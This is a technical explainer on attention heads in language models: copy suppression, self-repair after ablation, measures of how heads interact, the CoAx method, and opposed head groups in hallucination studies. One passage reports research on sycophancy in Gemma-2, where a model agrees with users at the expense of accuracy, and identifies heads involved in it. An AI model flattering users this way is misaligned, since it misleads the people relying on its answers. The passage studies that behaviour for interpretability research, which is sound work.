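Removing head 10.7's direct effect improves the logit difference on the indirect object task but raises the loss on ordinary text, so whether the head counts as opposing or supporting depends on the measurement. Only the loss on ordinary text reflects what GPT-2 was trained for, because training lowers the average loss on text in general, and sentences like those in the task make up very little of that text.

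A simple calculation shows when suppression pays. Suppose the model gives a copied token probability p, that the token is correct in a fraction q of such cases, and that a head subtracts c from its logit. The average loss then changes by:

q · c + ln(1 − p + p · e^(−c))

For small c this is approximately (q − p) · c, so a little suppression lowers the loss whenever the model overestimates how often the copied token is correct (p > q). Suppose p is 0.6 and the head subtracts 1 from the logit. If q is 0.3, the loss falls by about 0.18. If the copied token is always correct, as "Mary" is on the indirect object task, q is 1 and the loss rises by about 0.52.

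Head 10.7 also helps on ordinary text only on average. McDougall and colleagues found that it does harm on almost as many predictions as it improves. Harmful effects are also common among heads that researchers regard as helpful. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 are harmful on the majority but still lower the loss on average. One could probably build a narrow task on which almost any late head appears harmful.

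Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the right answer in a different task. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined earlier experiments in which the prompt makes a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeats the sentence without its last word. GPT-2 can complete the sentence by copying the falsehood or recalling the fact. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false word by 5 or 10 makes the model state the fact more often.

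The heads might be suppressing statements that conflict with what the model has learned, or suppressing copying in general. If the statement in the prompt is true, only general suppression would work against the right answer. Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening heads of this kind can also inhibit correct facts, which favours general suppression. So the heads support the right answer when the prompt contains a false statement and oppose it when the statement is true, and neither effect alone justifies calling them fact-recalling or error-producing heads.

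### Anti-induction and weaker cases

Copy suppression may also explain a behaviour that seemed unrelated to names. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that attend to the same token as an induction head would, but lower its logit instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues, who call these anti-induction heads, suspected that they were copy suppression heads responding to ordinary induction. On this account, induction heads predict a token that has already occurred, and the copy suppression head then lowers that token's logit.

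McDougall and colleagues tested whether these heads are specific to the indirect object task by scoring heads from several families of models on two tasks. They measured how much each head directly lowers the logit of the right name on the indirect object task, and of the right token in repeated random text. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. They report that head 10.7 ranked first on both. Random tokens have no grammar, so a head that scores highly on both tasks is unlikely to be using anything specific to indirect objects.

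The correlation excludes the heads that score on only one task. When McDougall and colleagues later made the comparison with ordinary text instead of the indirect object task, they found some heads that perform copy suppression without anti-induction and others that do the reverse, so the two behaviours overlap only partly. The meaning of "anti-induction" also varies between papers, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses it for copying in the backward direction.

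There is less evidence from other models than from GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key test on every head. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly opposed the right name on the indirect object task. This is a useful check because the test uses only the model's weights, not data from the task. But the test covers only the attention step, and they did not measure how much of either head's behaviour copy suppression explains.

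Copy suppression also appears in Pythia, a family of open models from a different developer, though the effect is weaker. Unlike GPT-2, the Pythia models were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and they have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Copy suppression therefore requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix, although either might make it stronger.

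### Why such heads form

Evidence that a head lowers the loss in a trained model doesn't establish why the head developed. McDougall and colleagues say this explicitly and offer three speculative explanations.

The first explanation is hedging, which Wang and colleagues had suggested. Once the model is nearly certain of a token, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss if the token is correct, but still increases the loss if it is wrong. A head that limits extreme confidence could therefore reduce the loss overall. In support of this, McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model's predictions more spread out, whereas most heads make them more concentrated. They also compared the model's predicted probabilities with its accuracy, and report that 10.7 reduces overconfidence more than any other head.

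McDougall and colleagues write that removing 10.7's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so either the reported change or the description of the head probably has the direction reversed. Even if the calibration result is sound, it doesn't favour hedging over the alternatives. By the calculation above, a small amount of suppression lowers the loss exactly when the model overestimates the copied token's probability, so any head that lowers the loss this way will improve calibration, regardless of why it formed.

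A second explanation is that the heads correct naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to predict repeats indiscriminately, and later heads may learn to suppress the ones that don't fit. The "All's fair" example is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, copying should develop before suppression or along with it, which McDougall and colleagues proposed testing on models saved at intervals during training.

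In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, these models give the repeated name a higher logit than the correct name on the indirect object task. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that copy the repeated name, and replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the released 160M model. At that stage, the head that later does most to lower the repeated name's logit was almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of that name. A thousand training steps later, that share was 85%.

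They also put the head's final weights into the early model, which raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. Suppression was therefore useful as soon as the model could copy, but the model had not yet learned to suppress. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, the suppressing head likewise had almost no effect at an early stage when information about the repetition was already harmful.

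The naive copying explanation predicts this order, but the match is incomplete. The heads that Dahiya and Blondin studied lower the wrong name, so they are supporting heads, unlike head 10.7 on the same task. A head that lowered any repeated name would produce the same measurements without responding to an earlier prediction. Copying could also develop before suppression without causing it. Dahiya and Blondin say that suppression may become useful only once a copying pathway exists, but that the training data might also determine the order. Separating these possibilities would require delaying copying during training and checking whether suppression is delayed too.

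The third explanation is that negative heads may form to cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. In models that do this, the current token's embedding tends to raise the logit of that same token. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, all of which share the matrix. But Pythia doesn't share it and still has negative heads, though weaker ones, so this can't be the general explanation. It could still explain why the GPT-2 heads are so strong. If it does, they should attend mostly to the current token early in training.

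The function words that 10.7 fails to suppress don't help to choose between the three explanations. Their unembedding vectors are short, so the model may be less confident about them and may have less immediate repetition to cancel. They are also common in all text, so one "of" does little to predict another, and early heads would be unlikely to copy it. Naive copying currently has the best support because it is the only explanation with evidence from training, but it is compatible with the others.

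### Suppression in larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copied tokens in ordinary text in Llama-2 models, such as 26.28 in the 7B model and 30.24 in the 13B model. These heads had much smaller direct effects on the logits than the GPT-2 heads. On the indirect object task the effects were smaller still, and the heads did not split into one group that raises the correct name and another that lowers it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour across more of them, and that Llama-2 may solve the task differently. They say they don't have a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

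*Forbidden Facts* (2023) describes a similarly distributed effect in the chat versions of Llama-2 when the prompt forbids the correct answer. The full suppression effect required 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model. An instruction triggers this suppression, so it isn't copy suppression in the sense of the three steps, but the result suggests that a larger model may not have a single dominant negative head.

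Campregher and colleagues extended their fact experiments to Pythia-6.9B, where the heads of interest are 17.28, 20.18 and 21.8. They found that the heads' effects depend on the subject matter and that the larger model's heads are more specialised. These heads are much less general than 10.7, whose weights suppress nearly the whole vocabulary.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examines head 31.13 in Google's Gemma 3-12B-IT, using prompts where negation rules out the answer the model would otherwise give. When the researchers restored the part of the head's output that comes from the answer tokens to its value without the negation, the log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129, making that answer about 14% more likely. The log-probability of the alternative fell by 0.028. The head therefore helps the model respond correctly under negation by suppressing the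 original answer. In an example where the answer changes from "Red" to "Blue", the head lowers the scores of variants of "Red" but raises those of words related to black, so other components must supply "Blue".

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives suppression a smaller role. It mainly finds that attention in the middle layers builds a representation of the negated concept. The same layers also suppress words related to the positive answer, such as "European" when the answer is "Europe", but an automated check found such words in only a little over 30% of examples. Both studies are evidence that attention heads in newer models can write against an answer. Copy suppression also requires that the heads attend to the answer because earlier components already predict it, which the reported effects don't establish.

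Opposition also occurs between whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers. Both attention and MLP layers are involved, and the cancellation occurs on nearly all tokens, whether or not the model is about to copy something. They did not find the cancellation in GPT-2, so it is probably separate from copy suppression.

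## How heads compensate when another is removed

A copy suppression head writes less when there is less to suppress, so ablating a name mover also changes the output of the negative heads after it. Other heads change too, and some begin to perform the ablated head's function. Together, these changes in later components undo part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair can make an important head look dispensable and can even reverse the sign of the head's effect.

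### A worked example

Suppose a name mover adds 3.0 to the logit difference. A later negative head reacts to it and adds −1.5, and a backup head adds nothing. Ablating the name mover changes all three contributions:

| Head | Intact model | Name mover ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Backup head | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Logit difference | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

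The name mover's direct effect is 3.0, but its total effect is only 0.7 because self-repair makes up the other 2.3. More than half of that repair comes from the negative head, which subtracts less when the name mover is removed but doesn't take over any of its function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn this comparison into a definition:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

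Rushing and Nanda apply this measure of self-repair to the logit of the correct next token, but it works equally well for a logit difference. In the example, self-repair is −0.7 − (−3.0) = 2.3. If self-repair exceeds the direct effect of a helpful head, the model does better without that head. Self-repair can also be negative for a helpful head, which means that later components relied on its output and do worse without it. They treat this as breakage rather than repair. The S-inhibition heads, for example, matter mainly because of this dependence, since they change where the name movers attend.

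### Compensation for the name movers

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small together. The logit difference fell by only about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads were already contributing 0.57 directly before the ablation, and this rose to 1.68, about three times as much, after it.

Self-repair may also explain why the logit difference rose when Wang and colleagues removed head 9.6 from their circuit, having already removed the other two name movers. Heads in layers 10 and 11 can change their output when 9.6 is removed, and they may have overcompensated.

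McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair comes from the negative heads. For each component c after the name movers, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x(c), with its contribution afterwards, y(c):

share of self-repair from c = (y(c) − x(c)) / Σ_i (y(i) − x(i))

In the worked example, the negative head's share of the net repair is 1.3 / 2.3, or 57%. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the net repair on one narrow task. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this to copy suppression, because the name movers entirely control how these two heads behave on that task. Any component that does worse after the ablation reduces the net repair, which increases the other components' shares.

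McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads work by a different mechanism from negative heads. A negative head attends more to a name when the name movers predict it. A backup head contributes least when the name movers are working, so it must depend on them in the opposite way. They also found that the name's unembedding direction in the residual stream has little influence on self-repair, so backup heads probably respond mainly to some other signal.

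Layer order also limits which heads can compensate for which. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so ablating one cannot change the output of the others. Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before the third, 10.0. Ablating the name movers therefore cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write, only how later layers and the final normalisation treat it. These two heads are probably better described as weak name movers than as heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

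### Self-repair in ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar behaviour for whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. They distinguish this from redundancy, in which spare components do the same work all along, because the later heads become more important only after the ablation.

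McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic change, and used a single dataset. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated passage, which left the head with a direct effect near zero. For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablation changed the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, measured over a million tokens. The same was true of many later-layer heads in other model families, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

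The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it was much smaller than the direct effect. On others it was larger, so the prediction improved when the head was missing. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was large on some tokens but had no clear relation to the change after ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair this head's contribution almost completely. They reject any simple rule, such as late heads always being repaired by 70%.

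### Repair without another head

Some self-repair doesn't involve a change in any other head or MLP layer. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. If ablation makes the stream shorter, the new scale S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream is amplified. For a head with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive:

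change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

We measure the logit here relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. Suppose the correct token's logit is 12, the head contributes 0.2 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 · 12 − 1.02 · 0.2 = +0.036. Ablation therefore makes the head appear to oppose the correct answer, even though the head was raising that answer's logit.

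A logit difference is less prone to this reversal because it is usually much smaller than the logit itself. If the head contributes 0.2 to a difference of 3.0, ablating it with the same rescaling changes the difference by 0.02 · 3.0 − 1.02 · 0.2 = −0.144. The sign still correctly identifies the head as supporting, but the measured effect is about 30% smaller than the head's contribution.

The amplification occurs because components often write in similar directions. When a head helps to predict a token, others usually do too, so removing the head's output shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another passage, on 99% when they replaced it with the head's mean, and on all of them when they replaced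 it with zero. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. No attention head or MLP layer comes after that head, so only the rescaling could have caused the reversal.

They estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, but it isn't entirely clear what this is a percentage of. They calculate it by dividing the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, but in their discussion they describe it as a share of all self-repair. They also limit each token's value to between 0 and 100%, so tokens on which normalisation made the damage worse count as zero. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

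MLP neurons can also compensate for the loss of a head's direct effect. If a neuron responds to a head's output by cancelling part of it, removing the head also removes the cancellation. This is called anti-erasure, and copy suppression heads compensate in the same way. Rushing and Nanda, who use the term, found that a few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most for head 30.8 restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

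The neurons that compensate most for a removed head vary with the text. When head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to this repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. There may therefore be no fixed set of backup neurons.

### Why later heads can take over

Nobody trains a model to tolerate these ablations, so it isn't obvious why it should contain backup heads. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the next token, and many layers each reduce the error in that guess. Several heads can then correct the same error, and the first one to do so leaves less for the later ones to correct. If that head is removed, the error remains and a later head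 corrects it.

Two observations about the indirect object task fit this account. Backup heads move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been ablated, and they do so on the task itself if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Backup heads and name movers therefore seem to respond to a shared signal that a name is needed. More general support comes from head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium. When Rushing and Nanda added the head's own output to its input, its direct effect shrank, as if the output also served as a signal that the task was already complete.

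The hypothesis fits some heads better than others. Rushing and Nanda note, as an anecdotal observation, that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads. They suggest that some jobs are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others are too complex for several layers to repeat. The job of the S-inhibition heads may be one of the complex ones. Self-repair could also be partly a side effect of ablation, as the repair from normalisation is, because ablation puts the model in a state that no ordinary input produces.

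### Interactions between heads

To find out whether two heads compensate for each other, researchers can ablate them separately and then together. The interaction of heads a and b is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(a, b) = effect(a and b) − effect(a) − effect(b)

A positive interaction means that losing both heads does more damage than the two separate losses would suggest. The following invented cases show how its sign depends on the relation between the heads:

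| Relation | Effect of a | Effect of b | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Redundancy: either head is enough | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Cooperation: both heads are needed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Name mover and its backup | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 | +1.0 |
| Name mover and negative head | 0.7 | −1.5 | 0.5 | +1.3 |

Cooperation gives a negative interaction because removing either head already stops the process, so removing the other does no further harm. A previous token head and the induction head that reads its output could work like this. The last two rows use the numbers from the worked example. The backup head and the negative head each have a positive interaction with the name mover, equal to their own contribution to self-repair. A positive interaction can therefore indicate either a head that replaces the removed head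 or one that no longer has the removed head's output to suppress.

For real heads, Gong and colleagues report that ablating the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This positive interaction is consistent with the small effect of removing the name movers alone.

The same measurement is harder to interpret when the metric is accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters on short stories, some of which gave a secret code word and later asked for it. Four of the 16 heads in layer 0 gave between 14% and 27% of their attention to the earlier code word, and no other head in that layer gave it more than about 6%. Zeroing the heads in the trained model had these effects:

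| Heads zeroed in layer 0 | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 |

The four single drops add up to 0.366, so the joint drop exceeds their sum by 0.326. Removing an arbitrary set of four heads would probably not have had the same effect. Zeroing the four control heads raised the model's loss on general text from 1.71 to 1.80, almost as much as zeroing the four retrieval heads, which raised it to 1.82, but it did not reduce accuracy on the code word.

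Xu describes the four heads as redundant, which is fair if it means the model can often answer correctly without one of them. But all four are in the same layer, so none of them can have changed its output to replace another. Later components might have compensated, or the heads might simply add more to the correct logit than a right answer requires. Suppose each head adds 1.0 to the code word's logit, and the strongest wrong word leads by 2.5 without them. With all four heads, the code word is ahead by 1.5. Removing one leaves it ahead by 0.5, and removing all four puts it behind. Accuracy therefore drops only when all four are removed, even though their effects on the logits are additive. Measuring the logits after each ablation would show whether there is any interaction beyond this threshold effect.

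*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports both cooperative and redundant groups of heads in Gemma-2-9B-it. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by giving the model personas that agree for different reasons. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for a persona that agrees out of warmth than for one that seeks approval or one that avoids conflict. Jain et al. classify two of these, 22.9 and 22.3, as synergistic because ablating both was substantially more disruptive than ablating either alone. In another subgroup, ablating pairs of heads caused little additional disruption, which they interpret as a sign that the heads are redundant and compensate for each other.

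These labels don't match the signs in the table above. Even if two heads are independent, removing both causes more damage than removing either one, so the result for 22.9 and 22.3 shows an interaction only if the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects. If it is larger, the heads might be redundant. If the heads in the other subgroup compensated for each other, removing both should cause much more damage than removing one. Little additional damage suggests instead that both heads are needed for the same process, or that a third component compensates for their removal.

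The metric could also make independent heads appear to interact. Jain and colleagues use KL divergence for related tests, and for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two independent heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction would therefore cause about four times the divergence of one head, or twice the sum of their separate effects. In any case, these heads account for little of the model's computation, since ablating all the most important ones together produced less than 5% of the layer's causal effect.

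The sign of an interaction between heads has the opposite meaning when heads are restored instead of removed. An independent researcher gave Qwen1.5-1.8B a list of four fruits, repeated three of them and had the model name the missing one. In a run on an altered list, restoring the original output of either of two heads in layer 12 recovered 17.2% of the difference between the original and altered runs. Restoring both recovered 74.8%. A result larger than the sum suggests cooperation, because each head helps more when the other is also restored. Heads in the same layer can't supply input to each other, as the researcher thought these did, so any combination must take place later. The experiment used one pair of prompts.

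### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every pair of heads is slow, and it can miss backups that respond only when several heads are missing. Gong and colleagues proposed a method called conditional co-ablation (CoAx) to find such backups. It works as follows:

1. Choose the heads whose backups are of interest, called the primary set. On the indirect object task, these are the three name movers.
2. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and record how all the logits change.
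3. Ablate the primary set and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head again and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the heads by the result.

For a candidate head u and a primary set S, the score is:

score(u) = E(change from removing u after S) − E(change from removing u alone)

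E measures the size of a change in the logits. If v(i) is the change for token i, and p(i) is the token's probability in the intact model, then:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ_i p(i) · (v(i) − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ_i p(i) · v(i)

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. It is zero when all the logits rise by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer. It uses two ablation runs for each candidate and two shared runs, which took 5.7 seconds in total for GPT-2 small on one GPU.

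The second ablation is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a simple construction in which a backup contributes only if the primary path is missing. While that path is present, ablating the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, just as for a head with no connection to the output. Removing the primary set distinguishes the two, and the resulting change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, including those that involve several primary heads at once.

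Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight known backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other candidates. A random ranking would average 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

| Score | What it compares | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model only | 0.603 |
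| AtP* with GradDrop, a corrected gradient estimate | Intact model only | 0.815 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | Ablated model only | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the two names | Both, and needs the right answer | 0.971 |

CoAx also did better than AtP* on average precision, scoring 0.557 against 0.174. This measure gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where a method can have many false positives despite a high ROC-AUC, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Part of CoAx's success comes from how Wang and colleagues defined backup heads, by what they do after the name movers are removed. A method that looks for heads that become more important at that point should find them. The last row of the table supports this, because its score is closest to the original definition and performs best. CoAx's advantage is that it comes close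 to that performance without being given the correct token.

Gong and colleagues also checked that the result depends on removing the name movers specifically. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With each of the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was 0.40, slightly below chance. Separately, keeping the normalisation scales at their intact values during the ablations raised the ROC-AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had obscured the backups rather than created them.

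Neither control shows that the heads CoAx selects carry out the repair, so Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers while holding other heads at their outputs from the intact model, which kept those heads from reacting. Holding the top eight CoAx heads fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backup heads and 0.27 for random heads (with a spread of 0.37). The heads CoAx finds therefore take part in the repair. The known backups had gained 1.11 in direct contribution, about twice the loss from holding them fixed, so other components probably compensate when the backups cannot react.

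Adding the eight CoAx heads to a circuit without backup heads also brought its response to the removal of the name movers closer to the whole model's. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24 in the detailed results, though the abstract gives 0.75 and 0.21.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. The CoAx ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, which covered name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding induction heads chosen by CoAx completed the circuit better than adding random heads, but it did better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

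CoAx also misses the repair that comes from negative heads. In the worked example, if size is measured as the square of the effect on the logit difference, the backup head scores 1.0² − 0² = 1.0. The negative head scores 0.2² − 1.5² = −2.21 because its effect shrinks when the name mover is removed. It would rank last even though it contributes more to self-repair than the backup does. CoAx can therefore find backups, but a full account of self-repair would also need to look for heads with strongly negative scores.

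### Interpreting a small or reversed effect

A small ablation effect doesn't show that a head does little in the intact model, because ablation measures how well the model performs without a component, not what the component contributes when it is present. In the Qwen experiment, an extreme case, zeroing all 16 heads of layer 12 on the original prompt left 92.6% of the logit difference, but restoring that layer's attention output on the altered prompt recovered 79.9% of the gap.

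Comparing the total effect with the direct effect narrows down the explanation:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanations | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, positive | Small | Self-repair | Hold later components at their intact outputs |
| Near zero | Near zero | Irrelevant head or dormant backup | Ablate it again after removing the heads it might replace |
| Near zero | Large, positive | Later heads use its output | Path patching to those heads |
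| Positive | Negative | Overcompensation or rescaling | Hold the normalisation scale fixed |
| Negative | Negative | The head writes against the answer | Examine what it attends to and writes |

A reversed total effect is therefore not enough to classify a head as negative, because it could come from the head's own output, the response of later components, or the normalisation step. Only the first would make the head negative in the same sense as 10.7.

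Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. To find a circuit, researchers only have to decide whether each component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a heavily reduced effect can stand out. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is partial, but less reassuring for narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, so a search that relied on total effects could easily have ranked them below less important heads.

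Ablation can show that a backup head is able to perform the removed head's function, but not that it performs that function on ordinary inputs in the intact model. Separate evidence shows that the backup name movers also move names on ordinary text when the model is intact. A head that has only ever been active after an ablation might just be responding to an unfamiliar internal state.

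## Groups of heads that push an output in opposite directions

A negative head such as 10.7 lowers the logit of whichever repeated token the earlier components predict, so it damps their effect rather than favouring a particular answer. Other studies report two groups of heads that favour different answers. For example, one group might raise the logit of the answer stated in the prompt, while the other raises the logit of an answer the model learned in training. Both cases produce ablation effects of opposite sign, so ablating one group at a time can't distinguish them.

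Ablating both groups together can help. Suppose a supporting group adds 3.0 to a logit difference, an opposing group adds −1.5, and everything else adds −1.0. If the opposing group is a rival, it adds −1.5 whether or not the supporting group is present. If it is a damper, it cancels half of what the supporting group writes. The logit difference is then:

| Heads ablated | Opposing group is a rival | Opposing group is a damper |
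|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Supporting group | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Opposing group | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both groups | −1.0 | −1.0 |

When the supporting group is already ablated, ablating a rival raises the logit difference from −2.5 to −1.0, but ablating a damper doesn't change it. The interaction with the supporting group is zero for the rival and +1.5 for the damper.

### Driving and resisting heads

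In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for opposed groups of heads in five open models that answer questions about images. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL families. Each question contains a false premise, such as a reference to a dog when the image shows a cat. An answer counts as a hallucination if it follows the premise instead of the image.

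They ran each model on the same image with two questions, one containing the false premise (the conflict run) and one without it (the clean run). They measured how strongly the model favours the false answer by its hallucination advantage:

L(x) = log p(false answer | x) − log p(true answer | x)

The two log-probabilities share the same normalising term, so L is also a logit difference. To score a head, they replaced its output in the conflict run with its output from the clean run:

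score(h) = average over 256 items of [ L(conflict run) − L(conflict run with h's clean output) ]

If L is 1.2 in the conflict run and 0.9 after the replacement, the score is +0.3 and the head is a driving head. If the replacement raises L to 1.6, the score is −0.4 and the head is a resisting head.

Jiang and colleagues call their method path patching, but they replace the head's whole activation and let the change reach every later component. In the terms used so far, this is activation patching, and the score is a total effect. A resisting head could write against the false answer directly, or it could change where a later driving head attends. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't be used to identify the edges of a circuit.

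"Resisting" means resisting the hallucinated answer, so swapping the two answers in the formula would turn every driving head into a resisting head and vice versa. The score also depends on the clean run, which supplies the replacement value. A head that favours the true answer in both runs, but more strongly in the clean one, counts as a driving head, even though zeroing it would make the hallucination more likely.

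In all five models, the driving scores added up to more than the resisting scores, by a factor of 1.51 on average. Resistance was more concentrated, with the top five resisting heads holding 27.2% of the resisting total and the top five driving heads holding 14.0% of the driving total. Using these averages, if the resisting total is 1, the top five resisting heads account for roughly 0.27 and the top five driving heads for roughly 1.51 × 0.14 = 0.21. The strongest resisting heads therefore outweigh the strongest driving heads, and the driving total is larger because of many weaker heads.

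Jiang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is one reason models can follow a false premise over visual evidence. The larger driving total is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The premise is the only difference between the two runs, so if it makes the false answer more likely, removing its influence head by head should lower L on balance. The two Qwen models also had larger driving totals, yet they followed the premise on only about 30% of the benchmark's test items. The concentration of the resisting scores is more informative, because the method does not guarantee it.

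### What joint ablation adds

The scores come from patching one head at a time before the model begins its answer. To find out whether the groups also matter while the model writes, Jiang and colleagues zeroed heads during generation and measured the hallucination rate on 500 held-out items. They used zero ablation because replacing activations with averages made the generated text unstable. Another language model judged whether each answer followed the premise. They compared five conditions:

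| Condition | Heads zeroed | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Reference value |
| Random | Random heads, as many as in the driving condition | Close to base |
| Driving | The 30 to 64 strongest driving heads, depending on the model | Below base |
| Resisting | The strongest resisting heads | Above base |
| Joint | The 30 strongest heads of each group | Between the driving and resisting conditions, and often near or above base |

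The driving and resisting conditions confirm the signs of the two groups. The hallucination rate was higher in the joint condition than in the driving condition, which suggests that the resisting heads still lowered the rate when the main driving heads were missing. If the resisting heads had only been damping those driving heads, ablating the resisting heads too should have made little difference.

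This comparison is cleanest in the two Qwen models, where the driving condition also removed 30 driving heads. In the other three models it removed 47, 50 or 64, so the joint condition left up to 34 of those heads active, and they could raise the hallucination rate even if the resisting heads were dampers. Driving heads outside the top 30 remained active in every model, so the resisting heads might have been damping them. The result makes pure damping less likely but doesn't rule it out.

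Removing equal numbers of heads also removes a larger share of the effect from the group whose effect is more concentrated. The joint ablation removed most of the resistance but left many weak driving heads, which probably explains why the hallucination rate often returned to or exceeded the base level. A joint ablation matched on total score instead of number of heads would show whether the groups balance each other. Measuring L after each ablation would also help, because the hallucination rate changes only when an answer switches.

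### Remembered facts against the prompt

A fact the model learned in training can also conflict with a statement in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the remembered capital and the stated one. They called heads that consistently favoured the remembered capital "memory heads" and those that favoured the stated one "in-context heads".

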